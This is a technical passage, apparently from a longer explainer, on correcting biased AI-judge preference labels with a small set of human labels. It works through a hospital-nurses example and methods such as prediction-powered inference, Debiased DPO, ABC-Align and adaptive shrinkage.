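estimate = (nurses' average) + λ × (judge's average on the N pairs − judge's average on the nurses' n pairs)

The bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the full correction. The variance is

σ²(Y)/n + λ²σ²(f)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n

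and setting its derivative to zero gives the best value:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) σ²(f)]

This form also shows why the judge helps. If the judge picks the longer answer more often on the nurses' pairs than elsewhere, those pairs probably include unusually many good long answers, and the nurses' average is probably a little too high. The covariance determines how much to adjust that average.

### An example with 100 human and 10,000 AI labels

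Suppose the nurses make 100 comparisons and choose the longer answer in 40. The judge chooses it in 62 of the same pairs and in 60% of 10,000 other pairs. Both choose the longer answer in 36 pairs and the shorter in 34. Only the judge chooses the longer answer in 26 pairs, and only the nurse does in 4.

The measured bias is 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22, so the full correction gives 0.60 − 0.22 = 0.38. The disagreement rate is 0.30, so ν − b² is 0.30 − 0.22² = 0.25, slightly more than the nurses' own variance of 0.24. The covariance is 0.36 − 0.40 × 0.62 = 0.112, so the best λ is 0.112/(1.01 × 0.24) = 0.46, and the estimate is 0.40 + 0.46 × (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.39.

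| Method | Estimate | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels only | 0.60 | 0.00002 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Nurses' labels only (λ = 0) | 0.40 | 0.0024 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 0.38 | 0.0025 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| Best λ (0.46) | 0.39 | 0.0019 | 0.31 to 0.48 |

The judge's own interval is very narrow and almost certainly wrong. With λ tuned, adding the 10,000 AI labels to the nurses' labels lowers the variance by 22%, as much as another 28 comparisons from the nurses would.

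*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that AI labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the two. Here R² is 0.22, so the reduction is about 22%. More AI labels would hardly help. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that unless the human and AI signals are perfectly correlated, the variance of these unbiased corrections has a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels.

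The nurses' inconsistency also limits R². If they are as inconsistent as the people in the retest described earlier, at least two-thirds of the variance in their labels is unpredictable. Even a judge that predicted the exact probability of each choice would make 100 comparisons worth no more than 150.

With k at 23, shrinkage towards the population average adds the equivalent of 23 comparisons, however many the nurses have made. The correction adds 28%, which is 11 comparisons at n = 40 and 280 at n = 1,000. It therefore adds more than shrinkage once n is a little over 80, and it doesn't require the nurses to resemble any other group.

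The hospital also has to estimate λ from the same few labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested this in simulations with 10,000 predictions, outcomes with a variance of 1, and prediction errors with standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 2. The tuned estimate was essentially never worse than using λ = 0 or λ = 1. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the formula puts the best λ near 0.5, which halves the variance even though the full correction (λ = 1) is no better than the human labels alone.

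### Which pairs the nurses should label

The pairs the nurses label have to represent the questions nurses actually ask, because a judge's errors can cancel in one set of pairs and not in another. Suppose the judge's rate is 0.20 too high on questions about drugs and 0.20 too low on everything else. If the nurses label equal numbers of each, the measured bias is zero. But if drug questions make up 80% of the assistant's work, the real bias is 0.12, and the correction removes none of it. Drawing the pairs at random from nurses' actual questions would prevent this.

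Developers often select the most informative pairs to label instead. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, point out that this changes the mix of pairs and can bring back errors that had cancelled. Their method estimates the judge's deviations together with the human reward, and chooses pairs that help tell the two apart. In tests with 17 AI judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, it reduced the loss from acting on a wrong reward by 29.1% compared with a selection rule that ignored the judge's deviations. Choosing pairs based on earlier answers is a problem for the basic method too. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume this doesn't happen, though some recent ones relax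 the assumption.

### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on the Bradley–Terry loss, with an answer's reward set by how much more likely the new model is to write it than the original model was. The corrected loss of Debiased DPO is

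(average loss on the AI-labelled pairs) − (weighted average over the human-labelled pairs of [loss with the AI's label − loss with the human's label])

When the judge and the human agree, the last bracket is zero, so only disagreements contribute to the correction. The same loss would work for a reward model. In the earlier example with a single length bonus, d, if all weights are 1, the loss is lowest when σ(d) equals the full prediction-powered estimate of 0.38. The bonus is then −0.49, compared with 0.41 on the judge's labels alone.

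The weights deal with answers that come from different models. If people judged answers from an older model and the AI judges answers from the current one, the older pairs may not be representative. Each human-labelled pair, with prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, therefore gets the weight

w = [π_AI(y₁|x) / π_human(y₁|x)] × [π_AI(y₂|x) / π_human(y₂|x)]

Here π_AI and π_human are the probabilities that the models behind the AI-labelled and human-labelled data would write that answer. If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write each answer in a pair, the pair counts four times. These ratios could be very unstable for long texts. If the current model gives each of 200 words a probability only 2% higher, the ratio for one answer is already more than 50. The weights also work only if both datasets have the same kind of prompts, so they wouldn't correct for a public dataset with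 few clinical questions.

Xia and colleagues prove that the trained model's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the estimated weights)

where v measures how flexible the language model is. The constant grows as the penalty for departing from the original model weakens. The human labels enter through ν/n, so the better the judge, the fewer of them the correction needs. At a disagreement rate of 0.10, the middle term is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and a judge that was always wrong. But this is an upper limit with an unspecified constant, and it doesn't guarantee an improvement over human labels alone. In the nurses' example the full correction was slightly worse than the nurses' labels at a disagreement rate of 0.30, and Debiased DPO has no λ to turn it down.

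### Tests with flipped labels

For the main tests, Xia and colleagues started with correct labels, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate an AI judge, and then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of the pairs. They compared Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixture and with DPO trained on entirely correct labels. In the sentiment test, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews, and it won when its review was more positive than the original model's. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels for that test, while the other two tests with flipped labels used real human choices. The tasks and opponents differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

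| Test | Naive mixing | Debiased DPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 40% flipped | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
| Summaries, 40% flipped | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Dialogue, 40% flipped | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

The correction closes 77% of the gap between naive mixing and correct labels on sentiment, and about 90% on summaries and dialogue. But the errors in these tests were random flips, which don't consistently favour one kind of answer. If people choose the longer answer 40% of the time, flipping 40% of their labels at random raises the rate to 48%. Flips at this rate move every preference closer to 50% without crossing it, so even the uncorrected labels favour the right answer on average. A judge with a slant, such as a preference for longer answers, can put the wrong answer ahead. Real judges have such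 slants, with three of the five models tested in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favouring longer answers and one favouring shorter ones. In theory the subtraction removes a slant as well as it removes random errors, but these tests don't show whether it does so in practice.

The last row is more realistic. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, labelled the pairs, and a much larger model from the same family stood in for people. The two agreed on 62.43% of pairs, and the correction closed 60% of the gap. You can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the small model's errors were biased in any direction.

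A more basic problem is that neither comparison model learned from the correct 20% alone. With 40% of labels flipped, ν − b² in the length example would be 0.39, compared with 0.24 for the human labels. For estimating a single rate, it would be better to discard the flipped labels than to fully correct them. The results show that correction beats naive mixing, but it might not beat ignoring the AI labels.

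Xia and colleagues also propose Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It trains the language model to raise the probability that people prefer its answers to the original model's. The AI judge estimates this probability on newly written answers, and the human-labelled pairs, reweighted towards answers the new model would write, are used to correct this estimate. The main bias term depends on the product of the judge's errors and the errors in the weights, so it is small if either is small.

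In the sentiment test, DIPO raised the win rate from 79.86% with naive mixing to 87.44%, compared with 96.44% for correct labels. On summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 66.19% to 71.71%, but Sampled IPO, an older method with no correction, reached 73.07%. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's result to 77.55%, which suggests that the basic version gives them too little weight.

### DeDPO for image models

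In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar loss on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, and they did include a model trained on the human labels alone. They took 5,000 pairs of images labeled with human preferences, kept those labels for 1,250 pairs, and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images, label the other 3,750. The table gives results on PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human choices between images.

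| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, naive mixing | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, 1,250 human labels did about as well as 5,000. The benefit was much smaller on a second dataset, where DeDPO scored 21.66 and 22.55 and naive mixing scored 21.69 and 22.52.

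Pham and colleagues also varied the judge. Qwen's labels matched people's on about 80% of pairs, while those from CLIP, an older model, matched on about 50%, which is chance level. Labels like CLIP's should add nothing, and with SDXL, DeDPO did score the same with them as with human labels alone (22.57). With Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, it scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's. That gain can hardly have come from information in the labels, so some of the improvement on the smaller model probably has another cause.

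Adding more AI labels made little difference. With about 1,200 human labels, DeDPO scored between 21.89 and 21.96 as the AI labels increased from 3,000 to 98,000, while naive mixing peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and then fell to 21.69. This fits the theory, since the correction stops the AI labels from outweighing the human ones, but the correction's precision depends on the number of human labels.

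DeDPO averages the AI-label loss over all 5,000 pairs, which amounts to fixing λ at N/(n + N), or 0.75. Pham and colleagues show that this is the same as training on ordinary AI labels for most pairs and on the following target for each human-labelled pair:

AI label + [(n + N)/n] × (human label − AI label)

If people label a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. When the AI's label is 1 and the human's is 0, the target is −3. With 100 human and 10,000 AI labels, the multiplier would be 101, so one careless choice by a nurse could have a large effect. A target of −3 is also not a probability, so a model that can change its prediction for that pair alone could keep lowering the loss by making the prediction more extreme. Training therefore needs some other restraint, such as stopping early.

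The judge must not have been trained on the human labels used to measure its bias. If it has memorised them, it will agree with people on exactly the pairs that should reveal its errors, and the correction will shrink to zero. Pham and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a separately trained judge to one that learns alongside the image model.

### When the sources share no pairs

A hospital can rerun an AI judge on the pairs its nurses labelled, but it usually can't ask the people behind a public dataset to label them too. It can then compare fitted rewards instead of individual labels. *Multi-Attribute Preferences* (Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi, 2024) developed a two-step method for studies such as food tastings, where the target is people's overall preference and the borrowed data is their judgements of taste, smell or appearance.

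The first step fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the data together, which gives each item a pooled reward u. The second step uses only the target's comparisons to estimate a difference, δ, for each item. It minimises

Bradley–Terry loss on the target's data with rewards u + δ, plus (ρ/2)|δ|²

The rewards stay at the pooled values when ρ is very large and depend only on the target's data when ρ is zero. Hermes and colleagues choose ρ by testing predictions on held-out parts of the target's data.

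This is a ridge penalty like the one for personal weights, but centred on the pooled fit. With the nurses' original 40 comparisons and 4,000 borrowed labels, the pooled bonus for length is 0.40. If ρ matches a standard deviation of 0.42 between groups, the second step moves the bonus to −0.11, the same as the credibility estimate. The method therefore removes only part of the bias. Hermes and colleagues prove an error bound that contains the gap between the pooled rewards and the target's, and no amount of borrowed data reduces that gap.

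To leave out harmful sources, they split the target's comparisons into three parts. They fit the model to two parts, once alone and once with each source added, and measure the loss on the third, repeating this until each part has served as the test. They keep a source if adding it raises the average loss by no more than a set tolerance, so sources that appear slightly harmful are kept. The tolerance is usually the standard deviation of the three losses without borrowing, with a minimum of 1% of the number of comparisons in a part.

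Splitting 40 comparisons into three parts leaves only about 13 in each. Adding a source whose rate is off by 0.20 would raise the loss on a part by less than 1, and the three losses vary by about that much by chance alone, so the rule could easily fail to exclude such a source.

In simulations with more data, selection worked well when some sources were close to the target. With 20 items, ten sources of very mixed quality and 500 comparisons from each, selecting sources cut the average error in the rewards from 0.37, using the target's data alone, to 0.25. The error was 0.17 when the good sources were specified in advance. But with ten items, five less similar sources and 1,500 comparisons from each, selection did slightly worse than the target's data alone, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.12. Pooling all the sources raised the error to 0.29.

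The method also needs every source to cover the same items. Preference datasets for language models mostly don't share answers, so a hospital would have to apply the two steps to the weights on shared features, such as length, instead of to the rewards of individual answers.

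## Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Prediction-powered corrections remove all of a judge's average bias, which limits how much its labels can improve the estimate. Suppose a judge gets the nurses' overall rate almost right, but its choices on individual pairs are uncorrelated with theirs. Its average over 10,000 pairs would be an excellent estimate of the nurses' rate. But the best λ depends on the covariance between the two sets of choices. That covariance is zero here, so the best λ is also zero and the corrected estimate would be the nurses' own average.

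Li and Ignatiadis (2025) describe the problem more generally in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*. The corrected estimate keeps the noise from the unpredictable part of human labels, however good the judge is. The judge's own average doesn't have that noise, and the judge only has to be right on average, which is much easier than being right about each pair.

### The variance floor

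Let σ² be the variance of a human label, σ_f² the variance of an AI label, and C the covariance between the two on the same pair. With unlimited AI labels and the best λ, the corrected estimate has variance

S/n, where S = σ² − C²/σ_f²

S is the part of the human-label noise that the AI labels do not explain. Frankel and colleagues show that with N AI labels, the variance exceeds the floor of S/n by C²/[(N + n)σ_f²]. In the example with 100 comparisons from nurses, S is 0.24 − 0.112²/0.24 = 0.19, so the floor is 0.19/100 = 0.0019. The hospital has practically reached it with 10,000 AI labels.

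Frankel and colleagues cite two other limits on unbiased corrections. When a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. A correction with a tuned λ can also do worse than the human labels alone, unless the correlation between human and AI labels exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of human labels.

### Two weights instead of one

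Frankel and colleagues' method, ABC-Align, gets below the floor by leaving in some of the judge's bias. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to reduce the loss. ABC-Align combines three such estimates: h from the human labels on n pairs, f from the AI labels on the same pairs, and F from the AI labels on N other pairs.

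estimate = a × h + b × F + (1 − a − b) × f

Here a and b are weights, and B is the size of the gap between the average AI and human gradients. For a reward model whose only parameter is a length bonus, B is the judge's bias in the rate, and the gradient noise is the label noise. Setting a to 1 gives the usual correction, with b as λ. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 uses only the AI labels.

Since f and F are equal on average, moving weight between them doesn't change the bias, which is (1 − a)B. The human and AI labels on the n pairs are correlated, and the other N pairs are independent of them, so the mean squared error is

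(1 − a)²B² + [a²σ² + (1 − a − b)²σ_f² + 2a(1 − a − b)C]/n + b²σ_f²/N

Suppose N is large enough to ignore the last term. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = (1 − a) + aC/σ_f². Putting this back into the estimate gives

estimate = a × [h + (C/σ_f²)(F − f)] + (1 − a) × F

The square bracket is the corrected estimate with the best λ, which has no bias and a variance of S/n. F is the judge's average, which has a bias of B and almost no variance. The error is therefore a²S/n + (1 − a)²B², and it is smallest when

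a* = B² / (B² + S/n) = n / (n + k), where k = S/B²

So a* is a credibility weight. It has the same formula as the earlier weight for a known bias, except that S replaces σ² because the corrected estimate replaces the plain human average. The error at the best weight is a* × S/n, which is below the floor for any finite bias.

Suppose there are 50 human labels, both noise variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5 and B² is 0.01. Then S is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and S/n is 0.015. The best weights are a* = 0.01/0.025 = 0.4 and b* = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

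| Method | a | b | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.020 |
| Best unbiased correction | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0150 | 0.015 |
| AI labels only | 0 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Best weights | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0036 | 0.0024 | 0.006 |

The AI labels on the human-labelled pairs get the remaining weight, −0.2. Here k is 75, so the judge's average counts as much as 75 human labels after correction. With 750 human labels, a* would be 0.91 and the method would be close to an ordinary correction.

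The benefit is large only when the judge is already nearly right. With 100 comparisons, if the judge in the nurses' example has a bias of 0.22, k is about 4 and a* is 0.96, so leaving in some bias reduces the error by only about 4%. If the bias were 0.05, a* would be 0.57 and the error would fall by 43%.

Mean squared error weights noise and squared bias equally, but the hospital may not consider them equally harmful. With a* at 0.4, 60% of the judge's bias remains, and every ward that uses the same judge gets an error in the same direction. Training a language model against the reward model could amplify that error.

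A real reward model has many parameters, and ABC-Align uses the same two weights for all of them. If a judge is reliable about accuracy but biased about length, the method can't accept its labels on accuracy while correcting them on length.

### Learning the weights during training

The best weights depend on B, S and C, which nobody knows in advance. An earlier method, PP-SSL, keeps a at 1 and adjusts b during training to shorten the estimated gradient, because noise adds to its average squared length. Choosing a this way doesn't work, because if the judge's bias points against the true gradient, leaving it in also shortens the estimate and makes it look less noisy than it is.

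Frankel and colleagues show that the average squared length equals the error, plus a constant, plus 2(1 − a)H. H is the dot product of the true gradient and the judge's bias, so it is negative when the two point in opposite directions. ABC-Align estimates H and subtracts the 2(1 − a)H term before adjusting the weights.

To estimate H, the method splits the human-labelled batch in two. It multiplies the human gradient from one half by the difference between the AI and human gradients in the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. If both factors came from the same labels, their errors would be correlated and the product would be wrong on average. Training starts with human labels only (a = 1, b = 0), and each batch adjusts these weights slightly.

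A single batch gives very little information about the bias. In the example with 50 human labels, the difference between the AI and human gradients on one pair has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Each half of the batch has 25 pairs, so it gives an estimate of the bias, which is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2. Multiplying the two estimates gives an estimate of B² that is right on average, but its standard deviation is 0.049, nearly five times the true value of 0.01. If there is only one parameter and the noise is normal, the estimate of B² is negative about 43% of the time. With the same total noise spread evenly over 20 parameters, the standard deviation falls to 0.011, still slightly above B².

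ABC-Align therefore relies on averaging over many steps. Frankel and colleagues prove that its average error exceeds that of the best fixed pair of weights by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. This doesn't guarantee good weights at any particular step or after a short run. In their experiments, they also smooth the estimate of H with a running average in which each new batch counts for 5%. This makes the estimate steadier but adds an error term to the guarantee.

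The proof also assumes that every step draws new human labels, whereas a hospital with 50 labels would reuse the same ones. Averaging over thousands of steps would then precisely measure the gap in those 50 labels rather than the judge's true bias. The squared gap in 50 labels averages 0.01 + 1/50 = 0.03, three times the true B². Putting 0.03 into the formula gives a = 0.67 and an error of about 0.0078. The hospital would rely on the judge less than it should, but its error would still be about half that of the best unbiased correction.

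Another difficulty is that the method balances bias against noise within each training step. Noise from different steps partly cancels over a training run, but bias does not, so weights that are best for one step may leave too much bias over the whole run. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their bound contains a bias term that further training does not remove, and they propose a variant that subtracts a running estimate of the remaining bias. With a fixed set of human labels, however, this variant would gradually become an unbiased correction again, with the same variance floor.

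### Tests of ABC-Align

In the first test, the true reward was a weighted sum of 20 features, and the training data had 50 human-labelled pairs and 5,000 AI-labelled ones. The AI judge used the true weights plus an error in a random direction, with size μ between 0 and 1. For μ up to 0.4, ABC-Align nearly matched training on AI labels alone and beat the other methods, mostly because it did better on pairs of almost equal quality. As μ increased, it gave the human labels more weight and its accuracy declined gradually.

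These judges were not very biased. The overall size of the true weights was typically about 4.5, so even with μ at 1 the judge would rank about 93% of pairs correctly. The test therefore shows that the method can benefit from a good judge, but gives little evidence of how it would do with a bad one.

Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, updating only the final scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They kept the original labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the remaining labels at random to imitate an AI judge. ABC-Align was the most accurate method in all nine combinations. With 1% original labels and 20% flips, it was right on 77% of unseen pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the original labels alone. With 5% original labels and 10% flips, it also scored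 highest on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, with 69.2% against 67.0% for PP-SSL.

Another experiment suggests that accepting bias accounts for only part of this lead. With 5% original labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align reached about 68% accuracy, slightly below the 69% reached with the best fixed weights (a of about 0.2 and b of about 0.8). The best fixed λ without bias reached 67%, while PP-SSL, which has to learn λ, reached 64%. Most of ABC-Align's lead over PP-SSL therefore comes from PP-SSL's poor choice of λ. Differences of one point are close to what chance could produce with 2,000 test pairs. It is unclear why accuracy was lower here than the 77% in the harder setting, which had fewer original labels and more flips.

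Random flips weaken every preference without reversing it, as in the tests of Debiased DPO. Frankel and colleagues therefore also used three real reward models as judges, and a fourth whose scoring layer was untrained. The first, Llama-3.2-1B, disagreed with people mainly about style, such as length and formatting. The table shows accuracy when 5% of the pairs have human labels. "Agreement" is how often the judge agrees with people.

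| Judge | Agreement | Human labels only | Naive mixing | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The last row is hard to explain. A judge that agrees with people half the time provides no useful information, so the best possible result should be close to the 66% from human labels alone. PP-SSL scores exactly that, but ABC-Align gains five points. Something other than the judge's information must be helping, perhaps a change in the effective step size or less overfitting to the human labels. The same effect could explain much of ABC-Align's three-to-seven-point lead over PP-SSL in the other rows. ABC-Align also did better with the second judge than with the first, although the first agrees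 with people more often.

The other two tests trained language models. For direct preference optimisation, Frankel and colleagues used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with 10% of the AI labels flipped. When 5% of pairs kept their original labels, ABC-Align ranked 72% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for naive mixing and 64% for the original labels alone. When 30% kept their original labels, the figures were 75%, 72%, 70% and 68%. These results measure how well the trained model ranks existing answers, so they don't show whether it writes better ones.

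The last test used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A check of the final answer supplied the trusted reward for some of the school mathematics problems, and a noisy reward model scored the rest. The reward model's bias changes as the trained model's answers change, so this version of ABC-Align estimates B² for each batch and uses it directly in the formula for a*. It replaces negative estimates with zero, which sets the weight on the trusted reward to zero for that step. The model trained with ABC-Align still solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of the training questions had trusted rewards and 75.2% when 30% did, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with PP-SSL.

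ABC-Align had the highest accuracy in every comparison with other methods on language models. But only the test with real judges involved a systematic preference for some styles, and it reported only overall accuracy. A hospital worried that its reward model favors long answers would need to know how often the model is wrong when the longer answer is worse.

### Shrinking across many problems

Li and Ignatiadis's method, Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage (PAS), estimates the judge's typical bias from many problems at once. A hospital group with 200 wards, each with its own preferences about length, would have 200 such problems. For each ward, PAS first calculates the corrected estimate with its own best λ. It then shrinks that estimate towards the judge's average for the same ward:

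estimate = w × corrected estimate + (1 − w) × judge's average, where w = ω/(ω + v)

Here v is the variance of the ward's corrected estimate, and ω is the same for all wards. Noisier estimates move further towards the judge's. ω has the same role as B² in ABC-Align and τ² in Bühlmann's formula.

To choose ω, PAS estimates the error that each value would produce. If the judge has labelled very many pairs, the estimate for one ward is

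(2w − 1)v + (1 − w)² × (corrected estimate − judge's average)²

The squared gap between the two averages includes the judge's squared bias for that ward and the noise v. The estimate's expected value works out to w²v + (1 − w)² × bias², which is the true mean squared error. When the judge has labelled fewer pairs, an extra term accounts for the correlation between the two averages, which share some AI labels. PAS averages these estimates over all the wards and picks the ω with the lowest average.

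Li and Ignatiadis prove that, as the number of problems grows, the average error of PAS is no higher than that of either the judge's averages or the corrected estimates. If all the problems have equal noise and unlimited AI labels, the error is at most

vβ² / (v + β²), where β² is the judge's squared bias, averaged over problems

This matches ABC-Align's best error, with v in place of S/n and β² in place of B², but β² is easier to estimate. In the earlier example, v is 0.015 and β² is 0.01. If the biases are normally distributed around zero, ten wards would give a standard error of 0.011 for β², which is still larger than β² itself. With 200 wards, the standard error would be 0.0025.

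If a judge overstates the preference for long answers by 0.10 in every ward, PAS treats this as a typical error of 0.10 and gives the judge less weight, but does not subtract the shared bias. With 200 wards, the hospital could measure that bias to within about 0.01 and subtract it before shrinking. This would reduce β² and let the hospital borrow more from the judge.

Li and Ignatiadis tested PAS on artificial data and on two real datasets, using people's labels for a random 20% of the items in each problem and predictions for the rest. With the first real dataset, the task was to estimate the average star rating of each of 200 food products on Amazon from the text of their reviews. The predictions came from BERT, a small language model, either as published or after further training on reviews of other products. With the second, it was to estimate the share of spiral galaxies in each of 122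 groups, using predictions from an image classifier. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths.

| Problem | People's labels only | Predictions only | Corrected | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, good predictor | 3.14 | 0.27 | 2.64 | 0.27 |
| Artificial, flawed predictor | 3.14 | 34.34 | 2.66 | 2.50 |
| Amazon, original BERT | 24.3 | 41.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Amazon, further-trained BERT | 24.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
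| Galaxies | 2.07 | 7.20 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

PAS had the lowest error in every row. Shrinking after correction reduced the error by 48% with the better Amazon predictor, but by only 6% with the flawed artificial one. The correction was necessary too, because with the original BERT model, shrinking the plain average of people's labels towards the predictions gave an error of 16.0, nearly twice that of PAS.

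PAS gave a better estimate than people's labels alone for 81% of products with the better predictor, 71% with the original predictor, and 67% of galaxy groups. The correction without shrinkage improved the estimate for 68% of galaxy groups, so shrinking lowered the total error there without helping more groups. None of these tests used preference data, but they included predictors with large biases, which most tests of ABC-Align lacked.

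### Conclusions about a single task

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) argues that shrinking the estimates reduces total error but can make it impossible to draw valid conclusions about any one task. Suppose a judge's bias is typically 0.10 but is 0.30 for one ward. With the weight of 0.4 from the earlier example, that ward's estimate is still biased by 0.18. A 95% interval based on the average error of 0.006 extends 0.15 on each side and would contain the ward's true value only about 28% of the time. An interval around the unbiased correction would extend 0.24 on each side and contain the true value 95% of the time.

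Li and Ignatiadis leave confidence intervals to future work and suggest aiming for the right coverage on average over all problems. That would not help the ward with the unusual bias, because better coverage elsewhere could offset poor coverage there. This matters less when training a reward model, which uses only the estimates, than when a hospital wants to report what one ward prefers.

Emmenegger and colleagues propose borrowing at an earlier stage. They use the labels from all the other tasks to fit a never-decreasing curve that relates AI scores to human ones. They adjust the AI scores for the task in question with this curve, then correct the result using only that task's human labels. If the curve is wrong for that task, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

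This approach can help only if the relationship between human and AI scores is curved. With the best λ, the precision of the correction depends on the correlation between those scores, and multiplying the AI scores by a constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change that correlation. A judge that only names the better answer gives two possible scores, and any adjustment to two values is linear, so the hospital would gain nothing. The hospital would need graded scores, such as the share of 32 votes that favour the longer answer.

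The method's main test compared language models' answers to election questions when the user stated a race or political party. Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers under two such descriptions. GPT-5-mini rated how similar the answers were in meaning for all 186 pairs in each task, and people rated 40 of those pairs, with five ratings per pair. Learning the curve from other tasks made the confidence intervals narrower than the standard correction did. Emmenegger and colleagues could not check whether those intervals contained the true values, because people had rated only some of the pairs.

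They could check this in a second experiment that treated GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and used a weaker model as the judge. When there were few labels per task and λ was tuned on the same labels used for the correction, every method's intervals contained the true value too rarely. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and, with a well-fitted curve, hardly changed the error. The nurses' interval of 0.31 to 0.48 used a tuned λ, so it is probably somewhat too narrow. Fixing λ at 1 would make their estimate slightly noisier than ignoring the judge, so the hospital would do better to tune λ on some of the labels and calculate the correction from the rest.

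## Setting weights inside the training of a reward model

A hospital that wants to know one rate can calculate a direct and a borrowed estimate separately and then average them. But a reward model is usually trained in a single run that fits a very large number of parameters at once, so the developer has to build the weight given to each data source into the training.

### Four ways to set a weight

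The simplest way is to multiply the loss on borrowed labels by a constant, c. Training then minimises

(sum of losses on the direct labels) + c × (sum of losses on the borrowed labels)

If the reward model has only a length bonus and each borrowed label has weight c, the nurses' 40 labels and the 4,000 borrowed ones give a predicted rate of (16 + 2,400c) / (40 + 4,000c). Setting c to k/N, or 0.00575, makes the rate 0.47, which is exactly the credibility estimate.

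A developer can instead leave the loss unchanged and draw a fixed share of each training batch from the direct labels. The predicted rate is then that share times 0.40 plus the rest times 0.60, so the share equals Z, and 63% of each batch should come from the nurses. By the time training has used each borrowed comparison once, it has used each of the nurses' comparisons 174 times.

Another option is Hermes and colleagues' two-step method, which trains on the borrowed labels first, then on the direct ones with a penalty for moving away from the first model's parameters. With a single length bonus, it gives almost the same answer as the credibility formula.

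Many developers skip the penalty and simply fine-tune, which means continuing to train the borrowed model on direct labels. Nobody chooses a weight, but the learning rate η (the size of each step) and the number of steps t imply one. With a single length bonus, each step on the nurses' average loss closes about 0.25η of the remaining gap between the bonus and the value that fits their labels. The implied weight is therefore

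Z ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.25η)^t

With η at 0.1, this is 0.22 after 10 steps, 0.64 after 40 and 0.92 after 100, so about 40 steps would suit the nurses.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, n. If the nurses had made only 10 comparisons, 40 steps would still imply a weight of 0.64, while the credibility weight would be 0.30. Training on each label exactly once, one per step, makes the weight depend on n. Ten comparisons then get a weight of 0.22 and a hundred get 0.92, against credibility weights of 0.30 and 0.81. This approximates credibility weighting fairly well, although the last of 40 labels counts 2.7 times as much as the first.

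### Where neural networks differ

These matches hold for a model with one parameter. A large network can memorise the nurses' 40 comparisons without much change in how it scores new answers, and training on each comparison 174 times makes this more likely. If the network can fit every label in both sets, the loss approaches zero whatever the multiplier is. The multiplier then mainly affects how quickly the network fits each set.

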